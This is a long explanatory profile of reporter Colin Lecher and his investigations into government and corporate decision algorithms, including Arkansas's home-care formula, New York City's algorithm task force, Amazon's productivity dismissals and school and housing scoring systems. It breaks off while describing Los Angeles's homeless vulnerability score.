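# Colin Lecher: career and reporting on technology policy and automated decisions

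## Who is Colin Lecher, and what path did his career take?

Colin Lecher is a New York-based reporter who writes about technology policy and the software that governments and companies use to make decisions about people. He works for The Markup, a nonprofit newsroom that investigates how technology affects society, and for its owner, CalMatters, a nonprofit news organisation in California. He joined The Markup in early 2020 from The Verge, a technology news site, and before that worked on Popular Science magazine's website.

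He is known mainly for his reporting on public bodies. He has covered a formula that cut home care hours for disabled people in Arkansas, the scores that rank homeless people for housing in Los Angeles, and a New York City chatbot that, as The Markup put it, he and his colleagues "caught telling businesses to break the law".

### Algorithms and automated decisions

Two terms recur throughout this work. An algorithm is a fixed set of steps that turns inputs, such as the answers on a form, into a result. *How an Algorithm Puts Black People’s Health in Danger*, an essay by Haroules and McCormack for the New York Civil Liberties Union, defines the term similarly and gives examples that include setting bail, making loans and assigning children to schools. An automated decision system is software that makes or strongly influences a decision about a person.

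Suppose a bank scores loan applications. It gives 40 points for a steady income and 20 for a clean repayment record, subtracts 15 if the applicant moved house in the past year, and lends to anyone with 50 points or more. A woman with a steady income and a clean record scores 60 and gets the loan. Her neighbour has the same income and record but moved in last month, so he scores 45 and the bank refuses him. The scoring rule is the algorithm. The software that reads the form, adds up the points and sends the letter is the automated decision system. It would still be one if a clerk signed the letters, as long as the clerk nearly always followed the score. The example doesn't require machine learning, in which a computer derives its rules from past data.

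Somebody at the bank decided to deduct 15 points for a recent move, and the neighbour may never find out. If the bank has his moving date wrong, the software will still refuse him.

Officials and companies that use such tools in health care hope to control rising costs by using a formula to distribute limited benefits or decide who gets care first, as Lecher explained in The Markup's *Can a Robot Decide My Medical Treatment?* (2020). He allowed that the intent might be reasonable, but also reported critics' view that these systems can magnify the damage of an error and entrench bias. Lenders have hoped that computers would remove human prejudice from their decisions, but The Markup (2020) wrote in a general guide to the subject that formulas repeatedly turn out to carry the biases of the people who write them. The hope and the objection can both be true of the same formula, because applying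 one rule to every applicant removes the influence of individual officials' moods but also repeats any mistake in the rule for every applicant it affects.

### Popular Science

The earliest firm date in Lecher's career is October 2013, when the masthead of Popular Science's *The Brilliant 10* (2013) lists him as an assistant editor on the magazine's website. Suzanne LaBarre, the digital content director, ran the site, which had its own staff of eleven, including contributing writers and interns. The April 2014 masthead still lists Lecher as an assistant editor there.

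Popular Science was a magazine of inventions and discoveries. Its October 2013 issue led with electric and self-driving cars, and its shorter items included a compact circular saw and a backpack for surviving avalanches. Lecher's work there is hard to reconstruct, because the list on the magazine's website that includes his byline gives no headlines. Tracing his later subjects back to this period would be a stretch.

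### The Verge

Lecher next went to The Verge, a site Vox Media launched in 2011 that mixes reviews of consumer electronics with news and long features. He joined at some point after the April 2014 masthead and no later than 2018, when he published the Arkansas story. He worked there as a news editor and as a senior reporter, the title he held when he left. His last bylines on the site are from January 2020.

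His staff biography at The Markup highlights his reporting from these years on automated cuts to health care, access to phone services in prisons, and the online gun market. Sites that review phones and laptops do not usually cover these subjects. The first two affect patients on state programmes and prisoners, who cannot easily switch providers when the service is bad.

Lecher's best documented award is for his Arkansas story, *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care* (2018). The Association of Health Care Journalists gave it third place for 2018 in the "large" division of its health policy category, and lists him as the only reporter.

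Lecher's biography at The Markup also mentions recognition from the Deadline Club, the New York City chapter of the Society of Professional Journalists, and from the Radio Television Digital News Association, a trade body for broadcast and online news. It gives no year, category or placing for either, so the awards could date from his time at The Verge or at The Markup. They may not have been first prizes, since the biography's use of "honors" evidently includes a third place.

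### The Markup

Talking Biz News, a site that reports on business journalists, announced that The Markup had hired Lecher as an enterprise reporter, someone who finds their own stories instead of following the day's events. His assignment was to write about the children and elderly people "taking the brunt of technological change". The notice is undated, but his bylines place the move between January 2020, when he was still publishing at The Verge, and 3 March, when his first listed article for The Markup came out.

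The newsroom had only just opened when he arrived. Julia Angwin and Jeff Larson, formerly of the investigative outlet ProPublica, had founded it in 2018 with Sue Gardner, an executive and journalist. Craig Newmark, founder of the classified advertising site Craigslist, gave $20 million. Angwin planned to base the reporting on data that the staff would gather through public records requests (legal demands for government documents), automated collection from websites and contributions from readers.

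A dispute among the founders delayed the launch by about a year. In April 2019 Gardner dismissed Angwin as editor-in-chief, and six of the seven staff journalists resigned. Gardner and Larson said that hiring and the launch had fallen behind schedule. Angwin said she had resisted an attempt to turn the newsroom towards advocacy against technology companies, which Gardner denied. The dispute bears on how to read The Markup's later work, because both women claimed to be defending a newsroom that reports and does not campaign. Gardner and Larson had left by late May. Angwin returned in August with most of the original team and with Nabiha Syed, a lawyer from BuzzFeed, as president, and The Markup began publishing in February 2020.

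Lecher's first article at The Markup was the explainer on health care algorithms. It ran in "Ask The Markup", a feature that The Markup's newsletter describes as answering readers' questions with the best available evidence. Lecher returned to Arkansas for the main example, so he kept covering his central subject almost without a break when he changed employers. The second of the three earliest pieces on his Markup author page was squarely within the job he had been given, and explains what the US children's privacy law does and does not do.

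Early in the pandemic, in March 2020, coronavirus tests were scarce, and with little federal coordination each state's health department was writing its own rules on who could get one. Lecher requested those rules from every state and the District of Columbia under public records law, according to The Markup's *Who Gets a Coronavirus Test?* (2020). The newsletter called the rules algorithms and explained the newsroom's interest in them: "Algorithms are how we encode our political decisions into machines and protocols." In this broad sense, a list of symptoms and risk factors that a doctor checks by hand is an algorithm, even with no software involved, and a reporter can request it like any other government document.

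Lecher still covered children, but in a different way than first assigned. Later in 2020, according to his author page at The Markup, he reported on remote learning using data on more than 800 Florida schools. He found large disparities, with vulnerable students hit hardest.

### New editors and a new owner

The leadership changed while Lecher was there. Sisi Wei replaced Angwin as editor-in-chief in August 2022, having worked at ProPublica and at OpenNews, which supports journalists who work with data and code. Interviewed for Nieman Lab's *A bigger focus on the human impact of technology* (2022), Wei argued that holding technology to account "is also so many other types of coverage", including labour, climate, health care, criminal justice and immigration. Her description fitted Lecher's work, which had covered technology through health care since his years at The Verge. Angwin left altogether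 in February 2023. A year later The Markup (2024) announced that Michael Reilly, previously of *MIT Technology Review*, would join as managing editor.

CalMatters acquired The Markup in April 2024, when the newsroom had 28 employees and $5 million in philanthropic funding. Wei, the editor-in-chief, became CalMatters' chief impact officer. Syed, by then chief executive, became a strategic adviser and planned to take a job elsewhere that July. Reference entries that still list them in their old roles are out of date.

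Lecher stayed on after CalMatters bought The Markup, and he remained in New York. His CalMatters biography refers to his "joining CalMatters and The Markup" as if it were one step, though The Markup hired him four years before the sale. Many of his articles now reflect CalMatters' focus on California, covering the state's privacy laws and the companies subject to them. Recent articles on his page at The Markup also include an analysis of defence contracts, which found spending rising, often in heavily Democratic districts, and a report on the Lincoln Media Foundation's heavy spending to promote conservative messaging presented as local.

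## What did he report on automated decisions at The Verge?

Lecher's main reporting on automated decisions at The Verge was a long feature about home care in Arkansas, published in March 2018, and 2019 news stories about New York City's government and Amazon. He also covered prison phone services and Armslist, a website where people advertise guns for sale.

### How Arkansas calculated hours of care

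Tammy Dobbs, whose story opens the Arkansas feature, has cerebral palsy and uses a wheelchair. In 2008 she moved to Arkansas and joined a state programme that pays for home carers through Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people with low incomes. A nurse allotted her 56 hours of visits a week, the most the programme allowed. An aide got her up at eight, came back at lunchtime and put her to bed in the evening, after which Dobbs lay for 11 hours where the aide had left her.

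Nurses had wide freedom to set people's hours of care until January 2016, when the Arkansas Department of Human Services switched to an algorithm called Resource Utilization Groups, or RUGs. An assessor still visited each person, completed a long questionnaire and typed in the answers. Lecher reported that only about 60 of the items affected the result, including fever, weight loss and ventilator use. The software scored those answers and followed a flowchart to sort the person into a group, and each group came with a set number of hours. For some people, scoring three instead of four on one of a handful of items meant losing dozens of hours a month.

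Dobbs's assessor came in 2016 and asked the usual questions about eating, using the bathroom and her mood. Her condition had not improved, but the computer cut her hours by 43 percent, to 32 a week. Dobbs pleaded with the assessor, but she remembers that neither of them really understood what had happened. She began working out whether to give up trips to church or a clean house.

A figure like 32 hours depended on two separate choices. The algorithm's designers decided how the groups compared, so that one might get two or three times the care of another. The state decided how many hours each group got. If one group gets twice the care of another, a state can set them at 20 and 40 hours, or save money by setting them at 15 and 30, without changing the flowchart. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported that most people in Arkansas could get fewer than 40 hours a week, and that only those with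 special needs, such as a breathing machine, could get more.

The tool came from InterRAI, a nonprofit coalition of health researchers. Its president, Brant Fries of the University of Michigan, started developing such algorithms for nursing homes in the 1980s. By 2018 health services in nearly half of US states used the group's tools. Arkansas officials defended the switch, saying that nurses' decisions had been open to favouritism and that the new assessment was "much more objective". Recipients replied that nobody had shown any such bias. The state also said that many people had gained hours, but recipients said it could not produce the figures. Almost half of those on the programme lost services, according to a federal appeals ruling in a later case, the Eighth Circuit's *Elder v. Gillespie* (2022).

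### The errors and the argument over them

Kevin De Liban, a lawyer at Legal Aid of Arkansas, began to hear complaints soon after the change. In 2016 Legal Aid sued in federal court on behalf of Bradley Ledgerwood, a young man with cerebral palsy whose mother had left her job to care for him, and an elderly woman named Ethel Jacobs. At that point De Liban did not know that an algorithm was involved, because nurses had told him only that the computer was responsible. Much of the evidence in Lecher's feature became public because of the lawsuit. Lecher drew on the court proceedings and a report that Fries later wrote for the state, and he also saw officials' internal emails.

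In court, De Liban asked Fries whether he could work out from a person's assessment which group they belonged in. Fries went through Jacobs's numbers. After a break, a lawyer for the state admitted that the software had been using the wrong calculation and promised to restore her hours.

The software vendor, the Center for Information Management, had installed a version of the algorithm that did not account for diabetes. Fries later estimated that the omission had hurt about 19 percent of people on the programme. A separate coding mistake involving cerebral palsy gave hundreds of people the wrong number of hours, mostly too few. The company's president, Douglas Zimmer, accepted blame for the cerebral palsy mistake but said that, as far as the company knew, the version without diabetes was the right one. Fries would not call the diabetes omission an error either. New York used the same version,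 and he thought Arkansas could reasonably keep it, even though it allotted less care and he judged the more common version a "slightly better" match for the state.

Dobbs may have lost some of her hours because of the cerebral palsy mistake, though Lecher left the question open. The department quietly reinstated the hours during one of her appeals, at about the time the mistake came to light, and De Liban suspected that officials wanted to save face.

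In the emails, officials discussed what they owed to people whose hours the coding mistake had reduced. Some suggested that anyone who had not appealed had given up the right to complain. De Liban asked Lecher how a person was supposed to appeal over a software fault the department itself had missed. Eventually one official wrote that compensating people "feels like the right thing to do".

Of 196 people who appealed at one stage, only nine won, most of them Legal Aid clients who succeeded on procedural grounds.

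Some of De Liban's other complaints are harder to judge. He told Lecher that one assessor recorded no foot problems for a person because that person was an amputee. He said people got wildly different scores even when their condition had not changed, though Fries said studies suggest this is rare. De Liban also said catching pneumonia could move someone into a group that received less care. Fries denied this, saying the algorithm allowed for such cases.

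Fries and De Liban agreed that Arkansas had handled the change badly. Fries had advised officials to let existing recipients keep their hours or to reduce them gradually, and he called what they did "really stupid". The two men disagreed about whether people need to understand the formula. Fries argued that a more detailed formula divides limited care better, that studies support the method, and that the public will have to trust the experts who designed it. He said his washing machine isn't simple either. But the owner of a washing machine can see whether the clothes come out clean, while Jacobs could not see that her score was wrong, and the department had not noticed either. De Liban said in court that finding the fault had taken a federal lawsuit, hundreds of hours and thousands of dollars. That episode is stronger evidence for De Liban's side than any of his odd examples, because it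 does not depend on whether the underlying formula was good.

Lecher compared Arkansas with Idaho, which built its own formula to set care budgets for severely disabled people. Around 2011, some budgets fell by as much as 42 percent, and the state refused to disclose the formula, calling it a trade secret. After the American Civil Liberties Union's Idaho branch sued in 2012, it emerged that the state had gathered deeply flawed data, discarded most of it and built the formula on the rest. Richard Eppink, the branch's legal director, said that the people who heard appeals could not understand the formula and felt unable to question it. Idaho later agreed to improve its system. Fries's argument for trusting experts is weakest in this case, because the state hid its formula and built it badly.

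### What the courts and legislature did

In November 2016 the federal judge ruled that the department had not properly told people why it was cutting their care, and ordered it to send notices in plain language that referred to the method and to each person's health. The department complied by listing which answers had changed since the last assessment, and then went back to using the algorithm. Dobbs got her hours back after the ruling but lost them again under the new notices.

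Legal Aid also sued in state court. According to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood (Majority)*, a summary of the 2017 ruling, the plaintiffs alleged an average cut of 43 percent, the same as Dobbs's, and the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order protecting their hours. On 14 May 2018, two months after Lecher's feature, Judge Wendell Griffen barred the department from using the algorithm at all until it had adopted the rule properly, because it had not given the public adequate notice in 2016.

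The department responded with an emergency rule that let it continue. Griffen held the department in contempt and suspended the rule. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported that the state Supreme Court reversed the contempt finding 5–2 in April 2019, holding that an emergency rule counted as proper adoption. The chief justice dissented, writing that the department appeared to have circumvented the order.

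Griffen's ban also hurt people who needed care, because the department stopped awarding hours to new applicants, saying it had no approved way to assess them. By the end of August 2018, 1,869 people were waiting and another 2,411 were overdue for a reassessment. De Liban wanted nurses to set hours again in the meantime, but the department said federal officials would not allow it. Luke Mattingly, who ran an agency for older people in central Arkansas, thought the cuts had been wrong but wanted the freeze to end. He told the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette that even 30 hours would make a big difference to someone who had none.

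The department held five public hearings on a permanent rule. In September a panel of legislators allowed the rule to proceed, but one of its chairmen told the disabled people who had come to testify that RUGs was "not the system we want". Griffen lifted the ban on 8 October, and in December lawmakers approved a replacement for RUGs.

In *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, his own account of the campaign, De Liban writes more simply that a court threw out the algorithm and the legislature told the state to get rid of it. That is broadly true, but Griffen had objected to how the department adopted the formula, and he allowed it back within five months. De Liban also credits press coverage, including a three-part series on Arkansas television, with making the state fix errors and keeping legislators under pressure. Lecher's feature was part of that coverage, but he doesn't deserve credit for Griffen's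 ruling, because the state case was under way long before he published.

Under the system that began in January 2019, assessors estimate how many minutes of help a person needs with tasks such as dressing, eating and bathing. The state also capped each person's yearly care costs at $30,000, $20,000 or $5,000, depending on need, and let people already above $30,000 keep most of their care for two years. The limits were meant to help slow Medicaid spending, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported. De Liban expected typical care to rise from about five and a half hours a day to six and a half, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette (2018). He put the average before 2016 at about eight hours a day.

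Software still helped decide who qualified. Nurses working for a company called Optum questioned each person, and an algorithm used the answers to assign a tier. Three people who had been getting 30 to 33 hours of care a week sued after the new assessment reduced or ended their care. They had appealed, which should have kept their care in place until a hearing, but they went without it for two or three months. The department conceded this and called it a mistake. Legal Aid of Arkansas (2023) says it had warned officials at least 18 times between 2016 and 2019 that they were routinely cutting off people who appealed. In December 2022 the Eighth Circuit allowed the plaintiffs to seek damages from the officials personally, and in August 2023 the department settled for $460,000.

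### Home care algorithms in 2025 and 2026

Private contractors now design the algorithms that many states use to decide who gets home care (WBUR, *States use algorithms to determine who gets at-home care through Medicaid*, 2025). The fullest recent evidence comes from Upturn, a nonprofit that studies technology in public services. For *Automation and the Fight for Healthcare*, Osman, Paul and Weil (2025) sent public records requests to all 50 states. Fewer than half produced documents, and four refused outright because of the vendors' commercial interests. The researchers obtained working algorithms from only five places, two of which had already released theirs.

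*Calculated Need*, by Osman, Paul and Weil, compared those five, which were Mississippi, Missouri, Nebraska, New Jersey and Washington, DC. The algorithms test eligibility and do not set weekly hours as RUGs did. Federal rules require each of them to measure whether a person needs the level of care that an institution such as a nursing home provides, yet the same person could get significantly different results from one place to the next. In Nebraska, meeting minutes show that the state's consultants offered to adjust the algorithm, if the state wished, so that fewer current recipients would qualify. This fits what Vincent Mor, a health policy scholar and InterRAI member, told Lecher in 2018, that the amount of care a state gives is as much a political matter as an administrative one.

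Missouri did better by publishing a draft of its formula in 2018. Upturn and others tested the draft before it took effect and projected that more than half of existing recipients would lose their care. The state revised it, and the final version removed far fewer people. Osman and colleagues nonetheless reject the goal of a fairer algorithm and want universal home care instead, since any such tool separates people who deserve help from people who don't. Readers can accept their evidence without sharing that political position. The Missouri case somewhat weakens their position, because checking the formula in advance saved many people's care.

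Automation has also spread to prior authorization, the approval that insurers require before they pay for a treatment. MACPAC's *Automation in Medicaid Prior Authorization* (2026), a report to Congress, says that states, medical providers, and the private plans that run much of Medicaid use artificial intelligence and rule-based algorithms to speed up these approvals.

### New York City's task force

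While Arkansas was replacing its formula, New York City was trying to find out what formulas it had. In 2017 the city council passed Local Law 49, which set up a task force on automated decision systems, the first of its kind in the United States. The law covered any computerised algorithm that city agencies used "to make or assist in making decisions". It asked for recommendations on six matters:

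- which systems the new procedures should cover
- how a person affected by a decision could get an explanation
- how to test whether a system fell more heavily on people of a particular race, age, disability or other protected group
- what to do for people harmed by such a system
- what to publish so that the public could judge how each system worked
- whether the city could archive its systems and their data

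Mayor Bill de Blasio appointed the task force's members in May 2018. Lecher reported in The Verge's *New York City's algorithm task force is fracturing* that almost a year later they had nothing to examine. At a council hearing in April 2019, officials said they had not settled what counted as an automated decision system and could not name one for the task force to study in detail. Julia Stoyanovich, a member from New York University, said that without examples "there was really no point in forming the task force at all".

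Jeff Thamkittikasem, who chaired the task force and ran the Mayor's Office of Operations, answered that some dissent was natural and that he hoped to have examples from the transport and education departments within weeks. Officials also pointed out that the law's wording could cover a calculator, and that privacy and security limited what they could hand over. Stoyanovich called this an excuse. The law's wording was a real problem, because almost any office software helps people make decisions. But the task force could have started with systems experts had already identified, which assigned pupils to schools and chose which buildings to inspect.

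The law had left members with little power. It gave outside experts no way to demand information, and it explicitly did not require agencies to follow the recommendations or disclose proprietary information.

The New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force (2019) published its report in November. Members had collected more than 400 recommendations from the public, experts and one another, and settled on general ones. They wanted the city to build its capacity to manage these systems, broaden public discussion and create formal procedures for sharing information and assessing tools. They listed briefings from a dozen city bodies, including the police and the education department. Meredith Whittaker, a member and co-founder of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of artificial intelligence, told Lecher that the presentations on automated systems "felt more like pitches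 or endorsements". She called the result a waste in The Verge's *NYC's algorithm task force was 'a waste,' member says* (2019), and said the city could have written the report without convening anyone. A city spokesperson replied that members had not agreed on everything but had reached consensus on the final text. De Blasio created the post of algorithms management and policy officer the same day.

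The city now publishes a list of its algorithmic tools, which agencies must report every year under Local Law 35 of 2021. The law covers tools that use machine learning, predictive analytics or a similar method to make or assist in decisions that materially affect the public. The first list, for 2022, had 31 tools. For 2025, 19 agencies reported 86 tools and another 39 agencies reported none, according to the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026). The entries describe each tool's purpose, data and vendor, and how far it operates without human involvement.

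One entry describes a model at the Administration for Children's Services, which handles child welfare, that ranks families by their risk of applying for a homeless shelter. The agency uses it to help decide whom to consider for 100 housing vouchers, and a service provider then meets the family before offering one. An entry like that could have helped task force members a lot in 2019. The list still depends on agencies reporting their own tools, and its requirement for machine learning or something similar may exclude simpler formulas, such as a fixed flowchart like the one that cut Dobbs's hours.

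### Amazon's automated dismissals

*How Amazon automatically tracks and fires warehouse workers for 'productivity'* (Lecher, 2019), published on 25 April 2019, was based on a letter from an Amazon lawyer to the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that handles complaints about unfair treatment of workers. The lawyer wrote it on 4 September 2018 in response to a worker's complaint about his dismissal. According to the letter, Amazon had fired "hundreds" of people at one warehouse between August 2017 and September 2018 for missing productivity targets. The company's system tracked each worker's rate and generated warnings and dismissals "without input from supervisors".

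The system also measured "time off task", the gaps when a worker was not scanning packages. CBS News' *Amazon under fire for software that recommends firing workers* explained that too long a gap produced a warning, and that repeated warnings could lead to dismissal. Managers asked workers each day about absences such as bathroom breaks, and could stop a warning if the answer satisfied them.

Amazon told Lecher that about 300 full-time workers at the Baltimore warehouse had left over their productivity in that period. The site had about 2,500 full-time staff in April 2019. If it was about the same size earlier, Amazon was dismissing more than a tenth of its full-time staff there each year for working too slowly. The company said that dismissals had fallen over the previous two years and that the process included retraining and an appeal. It also said it changed targets only when more than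 75 percent of a site's workers were meeting them.

Amazon also said that supervisors could override the system. That is compatible with what the lawyer wrote, since software can issue a dismissal that a manager can cancel. After publication, Amazon said that its outside lawyer had been wrong about the system's power to make decisions and that it was correcting the record with the labour board, according to KUOW's *Amazon denies report that it fires workers by robot*. The denial deserves some weight, but Lecher had relied on a signed statement that Amazon's lawyer made to a federal agency in the company's defence. Readers would have learned more from a count of how often managers had intervened than from either statement.

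The Senate HELP Committee, which covers health, education, labour and pensions, later investigated Amazon's targets. It concluded that Amazon falsely claimed its workers had no quotas, and that the company still required them to limit their time off task.

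## How did he investigate government algorithms at The Markup from 2020 to 2023?

At The Markup, Lecher and his colleagues gathered their own evidence, whereas much of the evidence about the Arkansas care algorithm had come from a lawsuit brought by others. They requested rules or data from government bodies under public records laws, analysed the replies, and published their method beside the story in a series called "Show Your Work". For their two largest projects, on high school admissions in New York City and housing for homeless people in Los Angeles, they also released their code. Lecher worked on both with his colleague Maddy Varner, a data journalist.

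He also wrote shorter pieces in these years. In one, listed on his author page at The Markup, he asked whether police algorithms for predicting domestic violence would work or would reinforce biased practices. Others covered nurses who work through an app and the 2023 US executive order on AI.

### Who could get a coronavirus test

In the week of 16 March 2020, Lecher sent identical requests for coronavirus testing rules to the states and New York City. Oregon answered within days. Its state laboratory could test about 80 samples a day. The Markup reported that the main way to qualify for a fast-tracked test there was to need hospital admission, show signs of a viral infection in the lower airways and have tested negative for flu. North Dakota refused, calling its rules confidential.

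By mid-April, 16 states had sent their rules and four other jurisdictions had already made theirs public. Four states and Washington, DC had denied or postponed the request. Hawaii's governor had suspended the state's public records law for the duration of the pandemic, and Lecher wrote a separate story about states that suspended such laws.

Lecher, Varner and their colleague Emmanuel Martinez combed through dozens of documents and sorted the rules by their criteria, according to The Markup's *Most Important Factor in COVID-19 Testing* (2020). To compare them, The Markup's *Can You Get a Coronavirus Test?* (2020) took five imaginary people through the rules:

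- A health care worker with only a fever was in the top priority group in Massachusetts but did not qualify for Wisconsin's state laboratory.
- Louisiana gave priority to homeless people with suspected infections, while many other states did not mention them.
- New York City told health workers to stop testing people who were not in hospital unless the result would change their treatment. Missouri still tested some of them, such as people with certain chronic illnesses.
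- A healthy 65-year-old with a fever qualified in Utah. Wisconsin put age alone in a lower priority group, which it could no longer test promptly.
- Illinois and Oregon listed prisons among the settings to consider, and Nevada gave priority to prisoners who were part of a cluster of illness.

Some of these contrasts may reflect timing more than policy. The memos were up to two weeks apart in a month when states kept rewriting their rules, and Massachusetts had already changed its rules by 2 April. The rules also applied mainly to government laboratories. Emily Bairos, a Massachusetts teacher whose household had symptoms, spent weeks trying to get a test and then got an appointment with a private provider, without learning what had changed. The Markup's *How We Analyzed States’ Coronavirus Testing Plans* (2020) linked to the original documents, so readers could check the dates. The newsroom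 was still adding replies in June.

### Unemployment websites and the companies behind them

Lecher turned to state unemployment systems at the end of March 2020, in The Markup's *Online Unemployment Benefits Systems Are Buckling Under a Wave of Applications* (2020). By early May, claims had passed 30 million. He and Mia Sato, The Markup's audience engagement editor, collected examples of problems for *How Unemployment Systems Are Failing Workers Around the Nation* (2020). Pennsylvania mailed applicants a PIN, and some waited more than a month for it. Florida and Tennessee took their websites offline to process payments. New Jersey assigned people an hour to file claims based on their Social Security number. George Wentworth of the National Employment Law Project said several states had added steps to prevent fraud and questioned whether these were now blocking people who needed the money.

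Through a public records request, Lecher obtained Florida call-centre data from Titan Technologies, one of several contractors. Titan was due to receive nearly $80 million. On 6 April, people calling to reset a PIN waited almost three and a half hours on average, and the longest wait was four seconds short of 12 hours. Between 18 May and 8 June, Titan's agents answered almost 700,000 calls, callers abandoned nearly 130,000, and nearly two million more got a busy signal, according to The Markup's *Need Help with an Unemployment Claim in Florida?* (2020).

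Titan called the figures from its first weeks unfair and said that callers had recently abandoned fewer than 15 percent of calls. That percentage probably leaves out busy signals. In the May and June data, callers abandoned about 16 percent of the calls that got through, but fewer than a third of all calls got through. The two million busy signals went to fewer than two million people, since one person may redial many times. A New York bartender told The Markup that he had called hundreds of times a day.

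Most of these failures kept people from applying, but Florida's software also made mistakes in its decisions. Daniel Rowinsky, a legal aid lawyer in Miami, said it had consistently failed to calculate benefits properly. He estimated that about 80 percent of his clients had received no money or the wrong amount because of a problem with their application. A person had to correct each error, so more applicants called the phone lines.

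In July, Lecher reported how much states had paid companies to build the systems. Florida paid the consulting firm Deloitte almost $78 million for a website that had errors from the start and crashed repeatedly during the pandemic. Pennsylvania's governor said the state had paid IBM nearly $170 million for a system it never got. The Markup (2020) reported that California gave Deloitte another $16 million in June 2020, although an earlier project there had cost almost twice the original estimate. Deloitte replied that it had not worked on Florida's system for five years and did not know whether anyone had maintained it. IBM said it had no part in the system Pennsylvania was using.

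Lecher took many of these figures from local newspapers and official audits, and his main contribution was to compare the states. Wentworth thought vendors and states probably shared the blame, because agencies expected to hand over a project and have all their problems solved. States kept awarding contracts, and Deloitte had won $141.1 million of pandemic unemployment work in 11 states alone, according to Bloomberg Law's *Deloitte, Others Reap Big Contracts from Unemployment Deluge* (2020).

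### How New York City's high schools choose pupils

Hajar Bouchour went to Park Slope Collegiate, on the fourth floor of a school building in Brooklyn. Its high school programme did not screen applicants, and 10 percent of its pupils were White. Millennium Brooklyn, on the floor below, screened applicants, and 46 percent of its pupils were White. Bouchour had applied to Millennium but was not admitted. She never learned why, though she wondered whether missing a week of seventh grade with flu had counted against her.

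Her story opens The Markup's *NYC’s School Algorithms Cement Segregation. This Data Shows How*, which Lecher and Varner published in May 2021 with The City, a local nonprofit news site. More than 100 of the city's high schools ranked or rejected applicants using admission screens, which are criteria such as grades or attendance. Each school set its own. One might require an average of 65 out of 100, which hardly keeps anyone out, while Eleanor Roosevelt High School on the Upper East Side required 94. The criteria were also hard to find out, and when researchers at Fordham Law School asked about 157 screened programmes in 2019, they got 20 replies.

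Each school ranked its applicants, and each pupil listed up to 12 programmes in order of preference. A central computer then matched the two sets of lists, using a method economists call deferred acceptance. The computer considers every pupil for their first choice. Each programme provisionally keeps the highest-ranked pupils it has room for and rejects the rest, whom the computer then considers for their next choice. A newcomer can replace a pupil the programme was holding if the school ranked the newcomer higher. Once no rejected pupil has a choice left to try, the provisional places become offers, with at most one per pupil.

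Suppose a school has one place left and gives test scores 40 percent of the weight, grades 30 percent and attendance 30 percent. Ana has 90 for tests, 90 for grades and 60 for attendance, so she scores 81. Ben has 80, 80 and 95, so he scores 84.5. If both list the school first, Ben gets the place. If the school ignored attendance, Ana would get the place, even with the same matching process.

The matching also makes a school's offer rate depend partly on where else its applicants wanted to go. If Ben prefers a different school and gets in there, this school's place goes to Ana. Ben then counts as an applicant who received no offer, even though this school ranked him above her.

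Through a public records request, the reporters obtained the number of applicants and offers by race at 75 high schools that screened all their pupils, for entry in autumn 2020. They called 27 of them top-ranked because the city had rated them far above average on at least five of six measures, such as graduation rates. The Markup's *How We Investigated NYC High School Admissions* gives these percentages of applicants who received an offer:

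| Schools | Asian | Black | Latino | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 75 screened schools | 9.0 | 7.8 | 7.8 | 10.4 |
| 27 top-ranked schools | 8.6 | 4.4 | 4.9 | 9.2 |

White applicants received offers about a third more often than Black applicants across all 75 schools, and about twice as often at the top-ranked schools. At Scholars' Academy in Queens, 103 of nearly 300 White applicants received offers, compared with 25 of 315 Black applicants. The totals count each pupil once for every school they applied to, so 4.4 percent is the share of Black pupils' applications that succeeded. The share of Black pupils who received an offer from at least one top-ranked school would be higher.

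The reporters said in their published method that they had no grades, test scores or attendance records for individual applicants, and did not know how high each pupil had ranked each school or who had priority for a place. The city did not give the race of applicants from private schools. It also withheld small numbers to protect privacy, so the reporters estimated them, but they covered only about 3 percent of offers. Without the pupils' rankings, this data cannot show exactly how much of the racial gap came from the schools' criteria and how much from pupils' preferences.

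Other evidence suggests the criteria mattered a great deal. Of the 75 schools, 64 screened for attendance or punctuality. A city advisory group found in 2019 that 25 percent of Black and Latino applicants could meet attendance requirements, compared with 37 percent of White and 61 percent of Asian applicants. Attendance can't be the whole explanation, because White applicants did slightly better than Asian applicants at the top-ranked schools.

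The clearest evidence comes from Eleanor Roosevelt, which had given priority to pupils from District 2, a wealthy and largely White part of Manhattan, until Mayor Bill de Blasio announced in late 2020 that high schools would drop such preferences. The share of its offers going to pupils from outside the district then rose from 1 percent to more than 60 percent, and the share going to pupils eligible for free or cheaper school lunches rose from 16 to 60 percent. It is hard to separate the causes, because the school had also begun reserving priority for poorer pupils and the pandemic had disrupted test scores and attendance records. But all of these changes affected whom the school favoured, and none altered the matching.

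The city's education department did not dispute the findings. Its spokesperson, Katie O'Hanlon, said the city was making admissions fairer and had consulted disadvantaged families. She cited a scheme in which more than 100 schools gave disadvantaged pupils priority, but only 10 of the 75 screened schools had joined it for 2020. De Blasio had also paused screens at middle schools for a year and required high schools to publish their criteria, but let them keep most other screens. Defenders of screening said that it simply measured academic strength and that high-achieving pupils should be able to learn together. Critics replied that richer families could pay for tutors and knew more about how to navigate the system.

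The Markup put the data and code on GitHub, a site for sharing software, so anyone can change the reporters' definition of a top-ranked school and run the numbers again. "Cement" in the headline is a stronger word than a single year of offers can support. The article itself said that the city's schools were segregated well before screening and that screening had reinforced the segregation.

### How Los Angeles ranked homeless people for housing

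The Los Angeles project grew out of Lecher's reading of Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality*, according to The Markup's *This Racially Biased Scoring System Picks Who Receives Housing in Los Angeles* (2023). He and Varner first requested data in August 2021 from the Los Angeles Homeless Services Authority (LAHSA), the joint city and county agency that coordinated homelessness services. They filed their last request in September 2022, after at least half a dozen follow-ups. The Markup published the investigation in February 2023. The Los Angeles Times also published it, as *Black and Latino homeless people rank lower on L.A.’s housing priority list* (2023).

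A homeless person who wanted permanent subsidised housing answered a long survey called the VI-SPDAT, which a case manager read aloud. The answers fed into 16 components, each worth one point or none. One component, for example, gave a single point to anyone who said they had been attacked while homeless, had threatened or tried to harm themselves or somebody else, or both. People aged 60 or over, or 17 or under, got an extra point. The total, from 0 to 17, was the vulnerability score, and people with higher scores got higher priority.

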